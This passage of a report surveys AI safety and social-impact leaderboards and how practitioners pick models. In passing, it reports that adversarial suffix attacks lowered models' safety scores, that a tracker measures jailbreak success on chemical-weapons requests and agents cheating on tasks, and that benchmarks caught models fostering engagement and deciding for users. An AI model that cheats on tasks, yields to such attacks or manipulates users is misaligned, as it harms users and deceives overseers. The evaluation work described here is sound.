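None of Foundry's safety rankings measures over-refusal, such as refusing harmless questions about medicine or law, and the quality index might not reveal it either. Liu acknowledges that no single open benchmark covers every aspect of safety, and that the results may make a model look safer or less safe than it is.

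### No published figures show an effect on customers

Microsoft's *Compare models using the model leaderboard (preview) (classic)*, a guide to the older version of Foundry, calls quality the most common criterion for choosing a model, "followed by safety, cost, and performance". If this order reflected real choices, safety would matter to more customers than cost.

The sentence is very weak evidence of what customers want. Microsoft cites no survey or usage data to support it. The same guide lists the leaderboards on Foundry's catalogue page in this order, so the sentence may only describe the layout. Microsoft's guide to the newer version of Foundry leaves the sentence out.

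In June 2025, PYMNTS's *Microsoft Plans to Rank AI Models by Safety* described Microsoft's safety leaderboard as "expected to influence" what customers buy through the company, and Verdict reported that thousands of clients had access to it. Neither Microsoft nor anyone else appears to have published figures on whether customers then moved to safer models.

Microsoft could find out, because it can see which models its customers deploy. It could compare deployments before and after June 2025, although new models and price changes would make the result hard to interpret. Showing the safety column to a random half of customers would give a clearer answer.

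Developers who don't want to choose a model themselves don't need to look at the ranking. Microsoft (2026) recommends Model Router to them, which picks a model for each request according to the type of work, cost targets and speed. Microsoft does not list safety among the router's criteria. The leaderboard leaves out part of the catalogue, because Microsoft does not test every model and gives priority to those it sells directly.

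### Three leaderboards outside the marketplace

Other harm and social-impact leaderboards have no catalogue attached, so practitioners have to look for them. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) introduced a ranking from the Stanford centre that built HELM. MLCommons, the industry consortium, grades AI systems with the AILuminate benchmark. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a project that examines how models affect the people who talk to them.

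| | HELM Safety | AILuminate | ImpactBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it tests | Harmful requests, social bias and over-refusal | Single replies, across 12 types of hazard | Treatment of users in long conversations |
| How it scores | Average from 0 to 1, higher is safer | Five grades, from Poor to Excellent | Pass rates, higher is better |
| Models covered | 81 in version 1.17 | 15 systems in English, as of September 2025 | 10 |
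| Updates | No new results since June 2026 | More languages and a risk label in development | Launched in October 2026 |

### HELM Safety's average hides large gaps

Kaiyom and colleagues wanted to give safety the kind of standard comparison that capability already had. They cite a survey that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers of leading models had used only 12 by March 2024. They ran 24 models on the same five tests:

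- SimpleSafetyTests has 100 plainly harmful requests.
- HarmBench asks, for example, for an email that will persuade a named person to click on a link.
- AnthropicRedTeam contains nearly 39,000 attempts by testers to provoke a harmful reply.
- BBQ has 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social bias. In one, a Christian and a Muslim both run from the scene of a bombing, and the model should say it doesn't know who planted the bomb.
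- XSTest mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that look dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

HELM Safety scores BBQ against correct answers. For the other four tests, it averages the scores that two AI models give each reply. Finding judges was difficult. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which ranked first for safety, graded only 73% of one weak model's replies to HarmBench, mainly because it refused to assess such harmful text.

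The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, collected scores from the October 2025 release. The last column of the table comes from AIR-Bench, another Stanford leaderboard, which tests for risks named in company policies and regulations. Higher scores mean safer models throughout the table.

| Model | HELM Safety average | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | AIR-Bench average |
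|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Grok 4 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |

Grok 4 is 0.14 behind GPT-5 on the average but 0.58 behind on HarmBench. HarmBench makes up a fifth of the average, so the 0.58 gap lowers Grok 4's average by only about 0.12. On each of the other four tests, all six models scored at least 0.92. A practitioner who looked only at the averages could reasonably think all the models were fairly safe.

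Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that most models released in 2024 and 2025 averaged between 0.90 and 0.98, and concluded that the tests may no longer separate the leading models. Stanford's AIMS Lab correctly labels SimpleSafetyTests as saturated, but it gives the same label to HarmBench, which still separated these six models clearly in late 2025. AIR-Bench also separated them clearly, and the Future of Life Institute lists its societal-risk scores as 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.32 for Grok 4.

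HELM Safety sends HarmBench requests directly, as Foundry does. Kaiyom and colleagues also tested nine models with an automated attack that adds a seemingly nonsensical string to each request. Scores fell by 26% on average. GPT-4 Turbo dropped from third to sixth as its score fell from 0.90 to 0.60, while the small Llama 3 8B rose from sixth to third because its score fell much less. A ranking like Foundry's could therefore mislead a customer worried about determined attackers.

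HELM Safety is also going out of date. Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* states that volunteers have maintained HELM since 1 June 2026 and that its leaderboards will receive no new evaluations. The existing scores remain online, but the ranking cannot help people choose between models released since then.

### AILuminate gives grades instead of scores

MLCommons wants AILuminate to inform buyers and policymakers as well as developers, and reports its results as grades. The official test in each language uses 12,000 secret prompts, which makes it harder for developers to train a model on the answers. Another 12,000 are public for practice. The prompts cover hazards ranging from violent crime and child sexual exploitation to defamation, privacy violations and unqualified medical advice.

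A system's grade depends on how often its replies break the rules compared with a reference. MLCommons builds the reference from the two safest small models that anyone can download. Suppose the reference gives 240 bad replies to 12,000 prompts, or 2%. The grades would then be:

| Grade | Rule | Bad replies in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of replies | Fewer than 12 |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference | 12 to 119 |
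| Good | Half to one and a half times the reference | 120 to 360 |
| Fair | More than one and a half times the reference | 361 to 720 |
| Poor | More than three times the reference | More than 720 |

Wide grades stop buyers from reading too much into small differences, which is sensible for a test that MLCommons says has substantial uncertainty. The drawback is that systems with 130 and 350 bad replies would both get a Good, while one with 361 would get a Fair. If MLCommons adopted a safer reference, some systems would also drop a grade without having changed.

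In September 2025, MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* graded no systems Excellent, four Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. All 15 used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so readers can infer little from the results about the models on sale in late 2026.

Mistral Large received a Fair rating on its own and a Good rating with a filter on its output. Foundry's main safety score cannot reflect the effect of a filter because Microsoft tests with its filters off. This matters to buyers because adding a filter may be cheaper than switching models.

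Developers can keep their systems out of the results, so a buyer cannot tell whether an absent system did badly. The draft results for Chinese list three omitted systems, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA. MLCommons says their developers either prohibited testing or asked it to leave out the results.

AILuminate tests only one prompt and one reply at a time, and MLCommons leaves out bias because it thinks measuring bias requires longer conversations. In a draft version that tests resistance to attacks, nearly every system did worse under attack, some by a full grade or more. MLCommons identified the systems by number instead of name, so nobody can use these results to choose a model.

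MLCommons (2026) announced a plan in February to turn AILuminate results into a simple risk label for company boards and purchasing departments. Its backers include KPMG, Qualcomm, Google and Microsoft. Google and Microsoft also develop models that AILuminate grades, which gives them an interest in how the label works.

### ImpactBench tests how models treat their users

ImpactBench is the closest of the three to a social-impact leaderboard. MIT and its partners launched it in October 2026, according to *Reading the Label on AI* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026). It has 460 measures of good behaviour, such as recommending professional help for a mental health problem, and 349 of bad behaviour, such as making value judgements for the user.

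For each measure, an AI model writes three situations, each with a teenage and an adult version. A second model plays the user and tries to draw out the bad behaviour over several turns. A third reads the conversation and decides whether the behaviour occurred. Testing ten models on all six versions for each of the 809 measures produces 48,540 conversations.

Long conversations reveal failures that a single reply would not. In one, a model gave balanced advice about a job offer, but when the user pressed for a definite answer, it told them to turn the job down. In another, a model first asked for a student's own ideas but ended up writing the whole essay.

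On average, the models showed the good behaviour in 68.7% of tests and avoided the bad behaviour in 53.1%. They did worst on learning, where the rates were 45.9% and 16.3%, often because they did the thinking for the student. In emotional conversations, they avoided encouraging the user to keep chatting in only 1.7% of tests. These rates come from situations designed to make models fail, so they do not measure how often these behaviours occur in ordinary use.

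The scoring is open to dispute because experts do not always agree on how a model should treat people. In the team's own checks, experts agreed with the AI judge in 80.5% of assessments. A majority of an outside panel agreed with the judge in 83.3% of cases, but the panel's members often disagreed with one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, their agreement ranged from 0.12 to 0.54, depending on the measure.

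MIT Media Lab's *AI Nutrition Label* grades each model on the harms it avoids and the good behaviour it promotes, and visitors can compare two models side by side. It does not name a best model, because MIT wants readers to concentrate on the areas that matter to them. The team found that broad groups of models stayed the same under different weightings, but some neighbouring models swapped places. Google's charitable arm supports the project, and one of the models graded is a Google Gemini model.

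### Newer rankings still concentrate on harmful output

Artificial Analysis, whose main index has no test of harmful requests, began to fill the gap left by HELM Safety when it added a separate Safety Index on 1 December 2026. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes how the index combines four public tests with a new one that uses common methods of attack. The index rewards models for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones, and the company wants it to help people choose models. Readers of the company's popular capability ranking can now find a safety ranking on the same site, but it is too early to know whether they use it.

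Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 78 models, including some of the most recent. In its test of attacks that seek help with chemical weapons, a single attempt had a 5.7% chance of succeeding against Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance against GPT-6.2 Astra, both from November 2026. Other tests cover agents, including how often they cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported large differences between agents, with open-weight models doing worst.

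A few rankings assess models' values instead of their responses to dangerous requests. EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* grades 17 models on respect for human rights, support for democracy, historical accuracy and avoidance of socially harmful actions. In early 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an A with 81 points and Claude Opus 4.6 had a B with 79. EuroSafeAI calls the results preliminary, and a two-point difference is weak grounds for giving the models different grades.

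Adding more rankings does not always add new kinds of information. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed the results of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Three underlying factors, all concerning what a model writes, explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context.

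### Developers report little about social impact

A leaderboard can rank only what someone has measured. Reuel and colleagues examined who measures the seven categories of social impact, from bias to moderation labour. They collected 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 183 later sources, such as research papers and leaderboards. Outsiders alone produced 152 of the later sources. For each category, the researchers scored a report from 0 to 3:

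- 0 if it said nothing
- 1 for a vague mention, such as "we check for bias"
- 2 for a concrete result with little about the method
- 3 for enough detail to understand the result

Developers' reports averaged 0.72 and outsiders' 2.62. Part of this gap arises because the researchers searched for outside studies that tested models on these subjects, so the sample excluded outsiders who reported nothing on bias, while developers who reported nothing got a zero. The figures are good evidence that developers often leave these subjects out, but weaker evidence that outsiders are more careful when both do report. The scores also reflect how much detail a report gave, not the quality of the test.

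Some developers reported less over time. Meta scored 3 for reporting on bias with Llama 1 and Llama 2 but only 1 with Llama 4, though it kept its 3 for environmental costs. Across all developers, the average score for environmental costs fell from 1.38 at the end of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. The trend for bias is less clear, because the average fell to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 but rose to 1.09 in the third, and each quarter covers only a handful of models. Only 12% of developers' reports mentioned the people who label data and moderate content.

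In interviews, developers gave commercial and political reasons for these gaps. One said that their company played down bias because of the political climate. Another said that companies kept quiet about the environment to avoid looking bad. A third reason was a lack of good tests, especially for privacy and labour. One developer said evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The interviews were few and anonymous, so they cannot show how common these motives are. But they suggest that developers would report more if buyers used the information, which buyers can't do until developers report it.

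### What a social-impact leaderboard would need

The four leaderboards cover the seven categories unevenly:

| Category | Foundry | HELM Safety | AILuminate | ImpactBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | No | Yes | Hate only | Yes |
| Sensitive content | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unequal performance | No | No | Separate grades by language | Compares teenage and adult users |
| Privacy | No | No | Yes | Yes |
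| Environmental costs | No | No | No | No |
| Financial costs | Price to customers only | No | No | No |
| Data and moderation labour | No | No | No | No |

Filling the empty rows depends on developers disclosing data, ideally with outside checks, but even willing developers may not have it. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that some computing providers will not reveal a data centre's postcode, so a developer who rents computers there cannot work out how clean the electricity was. The interviewees suggested standard reporting templates and new laws.

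The operator would also have to decide how to rank developers that disclose nothing. Suppose one company reports that training its model emitted 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide and its rival reports no figure. If the leaderboard leaves the rival out, only the company that reported its emissions risks a low rank. Putting companies that report nothing at the bottom would remove this incentive to withhold figures, but it would also penalise small groups that cannot afford to measure their emissions.

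Emissions need a common unit as well. If two models each emit 500 tonnes in training, but one answers a billion questions and the other a million, their training emissions per answer are half a gram and 500 grams. A ranking by total emissions could place them level despite this thousandfold difference.

An operator would also have to test less famous models to measure unequal performance. Reuel and colleagues found that outsiders mostly study popular American models, followed by Chinese ones. A leaderboard that relied on existing studies would have little information about a model built for speakers of a smaller language, even though its users might have few alternatives.

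Effects on people are even harder to measure, because doing so requires following actual users. A model can pass ImpactBench's tests of support for independent thinking without making anyone more independent, and MIT describes linking the tests to real outcomes as an essential next step. Such a study might take a year, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

Finally, someone has to keep funding the work, as shown by HELM, which no longer publishes new results. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that, for several safety benchmarks, about ten questions chosen to suit the model were enough to estimate its full score, which cut the cost by 97–99%. This would help an operator keep testing the answers of newly released models, but it would not help with measuring energy or labour.

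## How do practitioners say they use leaderboards when choosing a model?

A harm ranking can change a practitioner's choice of model only if rankings influence that choice. In interviews and surveys, practitioners mostly describe leaderboards as a rough guide, and many give more weight to colleagues' advice, their own tests or the price. The interview studies are small, and an investor in AI companies ran the main company surveys, so this research is better evidence of how people reason than of how common each habit is.

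### Eight researchers mostly asked their colleagues

For *The Trust Paradox* (2026), Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin interviewed eight computer science researchers recruited through the University of Waterloo in Canada. Three worked on language processing, two on human–computer interaction, two on computer systems or privacy, and one in another field. The interviewer asked each to describe the last time they had chosen a model for a project.

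| What participants reported | Number out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Relied mainly on recommendations from peers | 7 |
| Wanted leaderboards to show cost | 7 |
| Knew that developers can game benchmarks | 7 |
| Chose models largely by cost | 5 |
| Knew little or nothing about leaderboards | 5 |
| Wanted separate scores for different tasks | 5 |
| Used a leaderboard to narrow the field | 3 |
| Felt pressure to compare their work with the top models | 3 |

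One language researcher said 90% of their model use came from recommendations. A systems researcher picked ChatGPT because it was the first model to become popular in the lab. Participants also tended to reuse models that had worked for them in earlier projects.

The "paradox" in the title is that all eight participants distrusted leaderboards but still used them as a rough guide. This is hard to reconcile with the table, which shows that five barely knew leaderboards existed and only three used one to narrow their choice of models. The interviewer showed participants a short visual guide to the main types of leaderboard, so their distrust, and their unanimous preference for arenas over fixed benchmarks, may partly have been first reactions.

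Few participants seem to have asked for measures of harm or social impact. Some wanted to see how often models fail or hallucinate, and some wanted to see how environmentally efficient they are. Sadeghi and colleagues do not say how many, but neither request appears in their chart of common answers, in which the least common request came from five people. Only the systems and privacy researchers, at most two of the eight, asked for tests of resistance to attack or for information about a model's origins.

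The paper doesn't report any participant asking for a measure of stereotypes, abusive answers or help with crime. Participants had some opportunity to ask, because the interviewer's list of possible additions included fairness metrics. The list also included cost, which may have increased the number of participants who wanted it.

Eight people are too few to give a reliable percentage. Even in a random sample, seven out of eight would be consistent with a true share from 47% to almost 100%, and three out of eight with 9% to 76%. The researchers recruited through one department and by personal referral, so the sample was not random. All eight participants were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, who have less reason to worry about harmful answers than a company that offers a chatbot to the public.

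### Low scores rule models out more often than high scores rule them in

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed a wider range of people for *More than Marketing*. Of the 19 participants, all in the United States, eight were in research, eight in product development and three in policy. They included a nurse, a chief technology officer and a venture capitalist.

All of the practitioners used benchmarks to compare models, but a bad score was more likely to disqualify a model than a good score was to qualify it. One research engineer called a very bad result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. A good result was often enough for academics, who mainly wanted to show that a new method beat the old one. In product and policy work, a good result usually led to more testing, on the organisation's own data or by having people try the model. One software developer had never seen anyone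 launch a product, or decide against launching it, because of a benchmark.

Many of these examples came from teams deciding whether to continue with a model they were building. If a new version scores badly, its developers can look for the fault and fix it. A customer usually can't fix a model but can easily pick a different one. Low scores may therefore count at least as heavily against a model in customers' choices as in developers' decisions, although the study doesn't test this.

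One participant, a research scientist who built safety tests for a company, could not rely on public ones because the company defined safety by its own policy. The scientist's team rarely reported a single number, since one measure often improved as another got worse. The lack of a single number frustrated colleagues who wanted one to optimise. Another participant, a doctoral student working on medical AI, had found that multiple-choice results did not reflect how models performed in a clinic.

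Bias came up much less than safety. Hardy and colleagues labelled 20 interview passages as about safety benchmarks, 14 as about performance benchmarks and two as about bias benchmarks. These are counts of passages, not people, so one or two specialists could account for most of the safety total.

*TaMPERing with Large Language Models* (2025), a guide for researchers in public administration, advises against selecting or dismissing a model based on a leaderboard, partly because models may have seen the test questions in training. Hardy and colleagues' participants seem to have relied on leaderboards more to dismiss models than to select them.

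### What this implies for a harm ranking used as a filter

If practitioners treat harm scores the way Hardy and colleagues' participants treated benchmark scores, a developer would gain little by moving from third place to first in a harm ranking, but could lose customers by falling below the level those customers consider acceptable.

A filter changes the choice only if it removes the model the practitioner would otherwise have picked. In the earlier example with four models, a minimum harm-test score of 75 ruled out A, the most capable, but a minimum of 50 would have changed nothing.

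The order in which practitioners check capability and harm scores also matters. Suppose a practitioner shortlists the two most capable models, A and B, and then requires a harm-test score of at least 90. Neither passes. Model C would have passed, and it is only six points behind B on capability, but it wasn't on the shortlist. The practitioner now has to start again or lower the minimum, and lowering the minimum is less work. Someone who filtered by harm score first would have chosen C. A harm filter built into a capability leaderboard makes that easy to do. With a separate harm leaderboard, people are more likely to check only the models they have already shortlisted.

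Another problem is that public tests don't match an organisation's own policy. Suppose a harm test covers 12 types of hazard equally, and a model gives bad replies to 24% of the prompts about medical advice but to none of the others. Its overall rate is 2%, the same as if it had failed 2% of the prompts for every hazard. A health insurer should probably reject this model, while a bank that wants help with code might have no reason to. Neither could see the medical failures in the overall score, so a filter needs separate results for each hazard.

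An organisation can also write its own test. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) includes a case study with 36 Norwegian scenarios on subjects such as healthcare and public services. It compares two families of models, Borealis and Gemma 3, in four sizes each, with ten runs per scenario, for a total of 2,880 conversations. In the second-smallest size, Borealis was ahead by 24 percentage points in healthcare and 10.6 in safety, but nearly level in language. The paper presents this as a demonstration of the method, not as advice on which model to buy. Another AI model did the scoring, so an organisation that copied the method would still need to check that the scoring model's judgements matched its own policy.

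### Company surveys emphasise security and cost

The best-known larger surveys of companies come from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with stakes in AI companies. The firm surveyed 100 chief information officers in 15 industries for *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025). It reported that companies increasingly used outside benchmarks such as LM Arena as an "initial filter", then ran their own trials and asked employees for feedback.

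The firm had a financial interest in that finding. It had announced its investment in the company behind LM Arena 13 days before the survey came out (Midha, 2025, *Investing in LMArena*). The finding fits what the interview studies describe, but the discussion gives no figure for how many companies used LM Arena or any other outside benchmark.

Security and cost had become more important, relative to accuracy and reliability, as reasons for choosing a model. In this survey, security seems to mostly mean protecting company data, since it comes up in connection with where companies run their models. A model can keep customer records private and still produce abusive text, so the result isn't evidence that buyers want harm scores.

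One executive said that all the models were now good enough for most tasks, which made price more important. Harm measures could also become more important, because a buyer with several adequate models gives up little capability by choosing the least harmful one, though the buyer could just as easily choose the cheapest.

Companies that had built agents were reluctant to change models because they had written pages of instructions to suit a particular one and would have to retest everything. So a harm ranking would probably have more influence before a company builds its first agent than afterwards.

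*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) surveyed 100 senior managers at large companies. When established suppliers offered a suitable product, 65% preferred to buy from them, citing trust, easier integration with existing systems and simpler purchasing. The question was about AI applications, where the supplier may choose the underlying model, so a customer who buys an office assistant this way might never compare models on harm or any other measure.

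Andreessen Horowitz disclosed in the 2026 survey that it invests in OpenAI. It also noted that the participants were not a random sample and might be more advanced in using AI than other companies. Neither survey's discussion of its results mentions harmful output or bias as a reason for choosing a model. Trust could cover such concerns, but the 2026 survey does not explain what the managers meant by it.

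### In Amsterdam, experts and chatbot users had different priorities

*From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) is a study by Amsterdam's city government of how its own staff choose models. The researchers interviewed 18 people there, including data scientists, managers and policymakers. Even the technical staff found existing leaderboards confusing and did not know what common benchmarks measured. One of Sadeghi and colleagues' participants likewise could not say what a score of 68% or 72% on a well-known knowledge test meant.

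The Amsterdam staff also said that raw scores would tempt them to pick the highest-scoring model. They might then overlook one that worked just as well in practice and did better on the city's other priorities. This is a prediction about their own behaviour, but it suggests that people who distrust benchmark scores may still follow them.

The city then asked two groups what mattered most in a model. Seven experts from an advisory board rated ten qualities from 1 to 5. Six gave the top score to inclusion, meaning equal treatment of different groups, and five gave it to factual accuracy. Cost averaged 3.7. Among 429 users of the city's internal chatbot, quality and accuracy came first by a large margin, and inclusion and sustainability scored much lower than among the experts.

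Samson and colleagues suggest that the users were focused on getting their work done and might not know about the wider risks. The board's membership may also explain part of the difference, because its nine members included a diversity and inclusion officer and a sustainability officer. Another possible reason is that chatbot users notice a wrong answer immediately but may never learn that the model treats some residents worse than others. How much a harm score matters in an organisation may depend on who chooses the model.

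The team built a side-by-side overview of more than 30 models, with separate columns for accuracy, honesty, four kinds of bias, energy use, cost and openness about training data. "Honesty" is the share of test prompts on which a model admits that it cannot or should not answer. The overview has no total score. To stop readers from chasing small differences, it also converts accuracy and honesty into five levels:

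| Model | Accuracy | Level | Honesty | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.76 | 4 | 0.14 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium | 0.75 | 4 | 0.21 | 2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.71 | 4 | 0.21 | 2 |

GPT-5 would rank first on accuracy alone. The three models tie in the overview, so a reader has to look at other columns to choose between them, and GPT-5 has the lowest honesty score of any model tested. Coarse levels could therefore give harm measures more influence without adding them to the capability score. The team turned reasoning down as far as it could for every model that allowed this, which may have affected the results.

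The first version does not test how models handle violent or harmful language, which most public harm rankings measure, because the advisory board considered this less urgent than inclusion. The city could not measure the electricity use of commercial models that it could reach only through a paid interface, so the energy column is blank for them. Samson and colleagues recommend using the overview to shortlist models and then testing those on the actual task. They do not report whether any team has chosen a different model because of the overview.

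### Procurement rules ask for documents more often than scores

A public body could make harm results matter by requiring them from every supplier. The US government took a partial step towards this with *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which set rules for federal agencies that buy language models, except for national security systems. The rules implement President Trump's order that models be truthful and ideologically neutral.

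| Agencies must request | Agencies may also request |
|---|---|
| The developer's acceptable use policy | Results of the vendor's bias tests, and the methods used |
| A summary document about the model, system or data | Benchmark scores for bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy |
| Guides for users | Details of training and content filters |
| A way for users to report problems | Tools for comparing models |

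The summary document, often called a model card, may include known risks and benchmark scores, but the memo doesn't require any particular harm test. Reuel and colleagues found that developers often report little about social impact in such documents. In the memo, "bias" mainly means political bias. Its example of a bias test compares a model's answers to pairs of prompts on political topics, which would not show whether the model stereotypes disabled people or works badly in Bengali.

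In a footnote, Vought lets agencies use the disclosures more broadly when comparing offers, as long as the call for bids includes a relevant criterion. An agency could therefore give points for good results on bias. If it awarded 70 points for quality, 20 for price and 10 for bias, the total would be a composite score, and the agency would have the same problem choosing weights as leaderboard operators. It could also reject offers that fall below a set minimum.

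A newer federal contract clause applies mainly after the purchase. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, made the clause effective on 19 October 2026. The government may test a model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and can suspend its use at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias or weakens safeguards. An agency could use these powers to drop a harmful model, but the clause does not make suppliers compete on harm when bidding.

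In March 2026, a California order told state officials to make sure that AI purchases protect civil rights, civil liberties and privacy. The State of California's later *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) summarises the March order without mentioning a test or minimum score. N-9-26 also notes a new state law on certifying independent organisations to review AI models for safety risks. Their reviews could eventually give buyers evidence independent of the developer's own report.

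### Shortlisting, choosing and justifying

Practitioners can use a ranking to draw up a shortlist, make the final choice or justify that choice to others. The evidence is best for shortlisting. Three of the eight Waterloo researchers used rankings this way, and the 2025 company survey describes the same habit. Sayed and Schuldt also recommend it, along with reading each model's stated limitations, but their advice isn't evidence of what practitioners do. These findings and recommendations concern rankings by capability or general preference, and none of the studies describes practitioners shortlisting models from a public harm ranking.

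Few people say that a ranking decided their final choice, but self-reports may understate its influence. Choosing a model for its rank can sound careless, and Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have wanted to appear competent. Rankings can also influence people indirectly. If colleagues try a model because it ranks first and then recommend it, someone who follows their advice can truthfully say that they relied on their peers. Market data can help show whether models gain users as they rise in the rankings, but not why each user chose them.

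There is little evidence on how practitioners use leaderboards to justify their choice of model, and most of it concerns academic research. The three language researchers in Waterloo said that reviewers expected comparisons with the leading models. One of Hardy and colleagues' participants said that a paper would not be published if its method failed to beat the benchmark. Both examples are about showing the value of research rather than defending a purchase. Sadeghi and colleagues' interview guide included a question about citing a ranking to justify a model choice, but their paper does not report the answers. The 2025 company survey compares outside benchmarks to the "Magic Quadrant", a chart of software suppliers from the research company Gartner. A manager could show either to a superior, but the survey did not measure how often this happens.

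Practitioners may need more help justifying a model choice based on harm than one based on capability. They can show colleagues that a model writes good code by running it, but it is harder to defend a more expensive or less capable model because it treats people more fairly. An independent ranking could help. Some teams in Amsterdam wanted more political guidance on choosing models for sensitive projects, which suggests they would welcome this kind of support.

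## Does a higher rank bring a model more use?

In interviews, practitioners described leaderboards as a rough guide, but people do not always know what influenced them. Usage records can help check the interview answers because they show which models people ran or downloaded. In these records, the most capable models are often not the most used, and people's choices depend heavily on price and task. It is much harder to tell how much extra use a model gets from its rank.

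### The most used models are often not the highest ranked

OpenRouter lets programmers and companies use hundreds of models through one account. It ranks models by the number of tokens (words and parts of words) they read and write. According to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 processed 77.8 trillion tokens in the week to 7 December 2026, almost eight times as many as Claude Opus 5.5, which ranked fourth. No version of Claude Fable, which shared first place in the Rails ranking in September, was among the ten most used.

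Rank and use also differed in August. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter that month were open-weight. On 1 September, the top four models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index were all closed, meaning that only their developers and partner companies offer them. At most two of those four can therefore have been among OpenRouter's ten most used models in August.

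Token counts measure volume, not spending. A company that runs a cheap model all day to sort emails uses far more tokens than one that asks an expensive model a few hard questions. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) found that open models processed about 21% of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025 but brought in only 4% of the revenue. Closed models would have done much better in a ranking by spending.

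### The task affects how much capability people pay for

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, matched OpenRouter's records with scores on the Intelligence Index. They then calculated the average score of the models people used for each kind of task in late 2025, giving more weight to models with more use:

| Task | Average index score of the models used |
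|---|---|
| Programming | 0.51 |
| Science | 0.47 |
| Trivia | 0.37 |
| Translation | 0.32 |

The best model available scored above 0.7, but about 90% of tokens went to models that scored 0.6 or less. Translators and programmers also used different models, which would not have happened if everyone had picked the top-ranked one. A general capability rank therefore has limited influence on people with simple tasks, though they may still use it to choose among cheap models.

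OpenRouter's customers are not typical AI users. Many are young companies that build apps, and programming made up nearly half of recent use. In a later journal version, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis also rely on OpenRouter data and again find that no single model dominates across uses.

New releases did not always draw customers away from rivals. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. Six months later, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 gained a very large share of use within a week. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to low prices and partnerships with coding apps, one of which offered the model for free.

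The researchers also had records from companies that used models through Microsoft's Azure service between July 2023 and June 2025. In any given month, more than half of the companies used only one model. The share using several rose from about 25% to 50% over the two years, but one model still accounted for over 90% of use at most of these companies. The researchers think the companies were mostly trying out the other models. If so, a change in rank may matter little to a company that has already settled on a model. Azure offered few popular models from companies other than OpenAI at the time, so the figures may overstate how loyal companies were.

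### Many customers passed over cheaper models with better scores

Closed models had most of the use, even though open models with the same index score cost about 90% less. Demirer and colleagues say in their introduction that open models' share of tokens was "consistently below 30%", but their detailed results show it rising from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August and falling back to 25% in December. Nagle and Yue, who also used OpenRouter data, found a range of 15% to 30% between May and September. The figures may differ because the two teams treated free use differently.

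Nagle and Yue looked for cases where an open model was both cheaper and better than a closed one. In mid-2025, the open model Qwen 235B scored 0.75 on a test of graduate-level science, against 0.67 for GPT-4.1, and 0.52 on a coding test, against 0.46. Qwen cost $0.18 per million tokens and GPT-4.1 cost $2.00, yet GPT-4.1 still had far more use.

To see how general this was, they estimated the following relationship across models:

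log(tokens) = β₁ × log(price) + β₂ × benchmark scores + β₃ × open + error

The variable "open" marks whether a model is open, and β₃ compares its use with that of a closed model with the same price and scores. Estimates of β₃ ranged from about −1.0 to −2.1. Since e^−1.0 is 0.37 and e^−2.1 is 0.12, open models had between 63% and 88% less use than comparable closed ones. The estimates became less certain when the researchers let the effect of benchmark scores differ between open and closed models.

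These customers were clearly not choosing on score and price alone. Nagle and Yue suggest that some did not know about the newer models, and that others trusted an established company more or had already adapted their software to a particular model. They stress that their estimates are descriptive, so they cannot say which reason mattered most.

Customers have since become much more willing to use open models. Kitson (2026) reports in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that open models processed 56% of the tokens on Vercel's AI Gateway, a service similar to OpenRouter, in August 2026. Mozilla reports that DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests on OpenRouter that month, after Google led for 51 weeks.

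### What people prefer when they cannot see a model's rank

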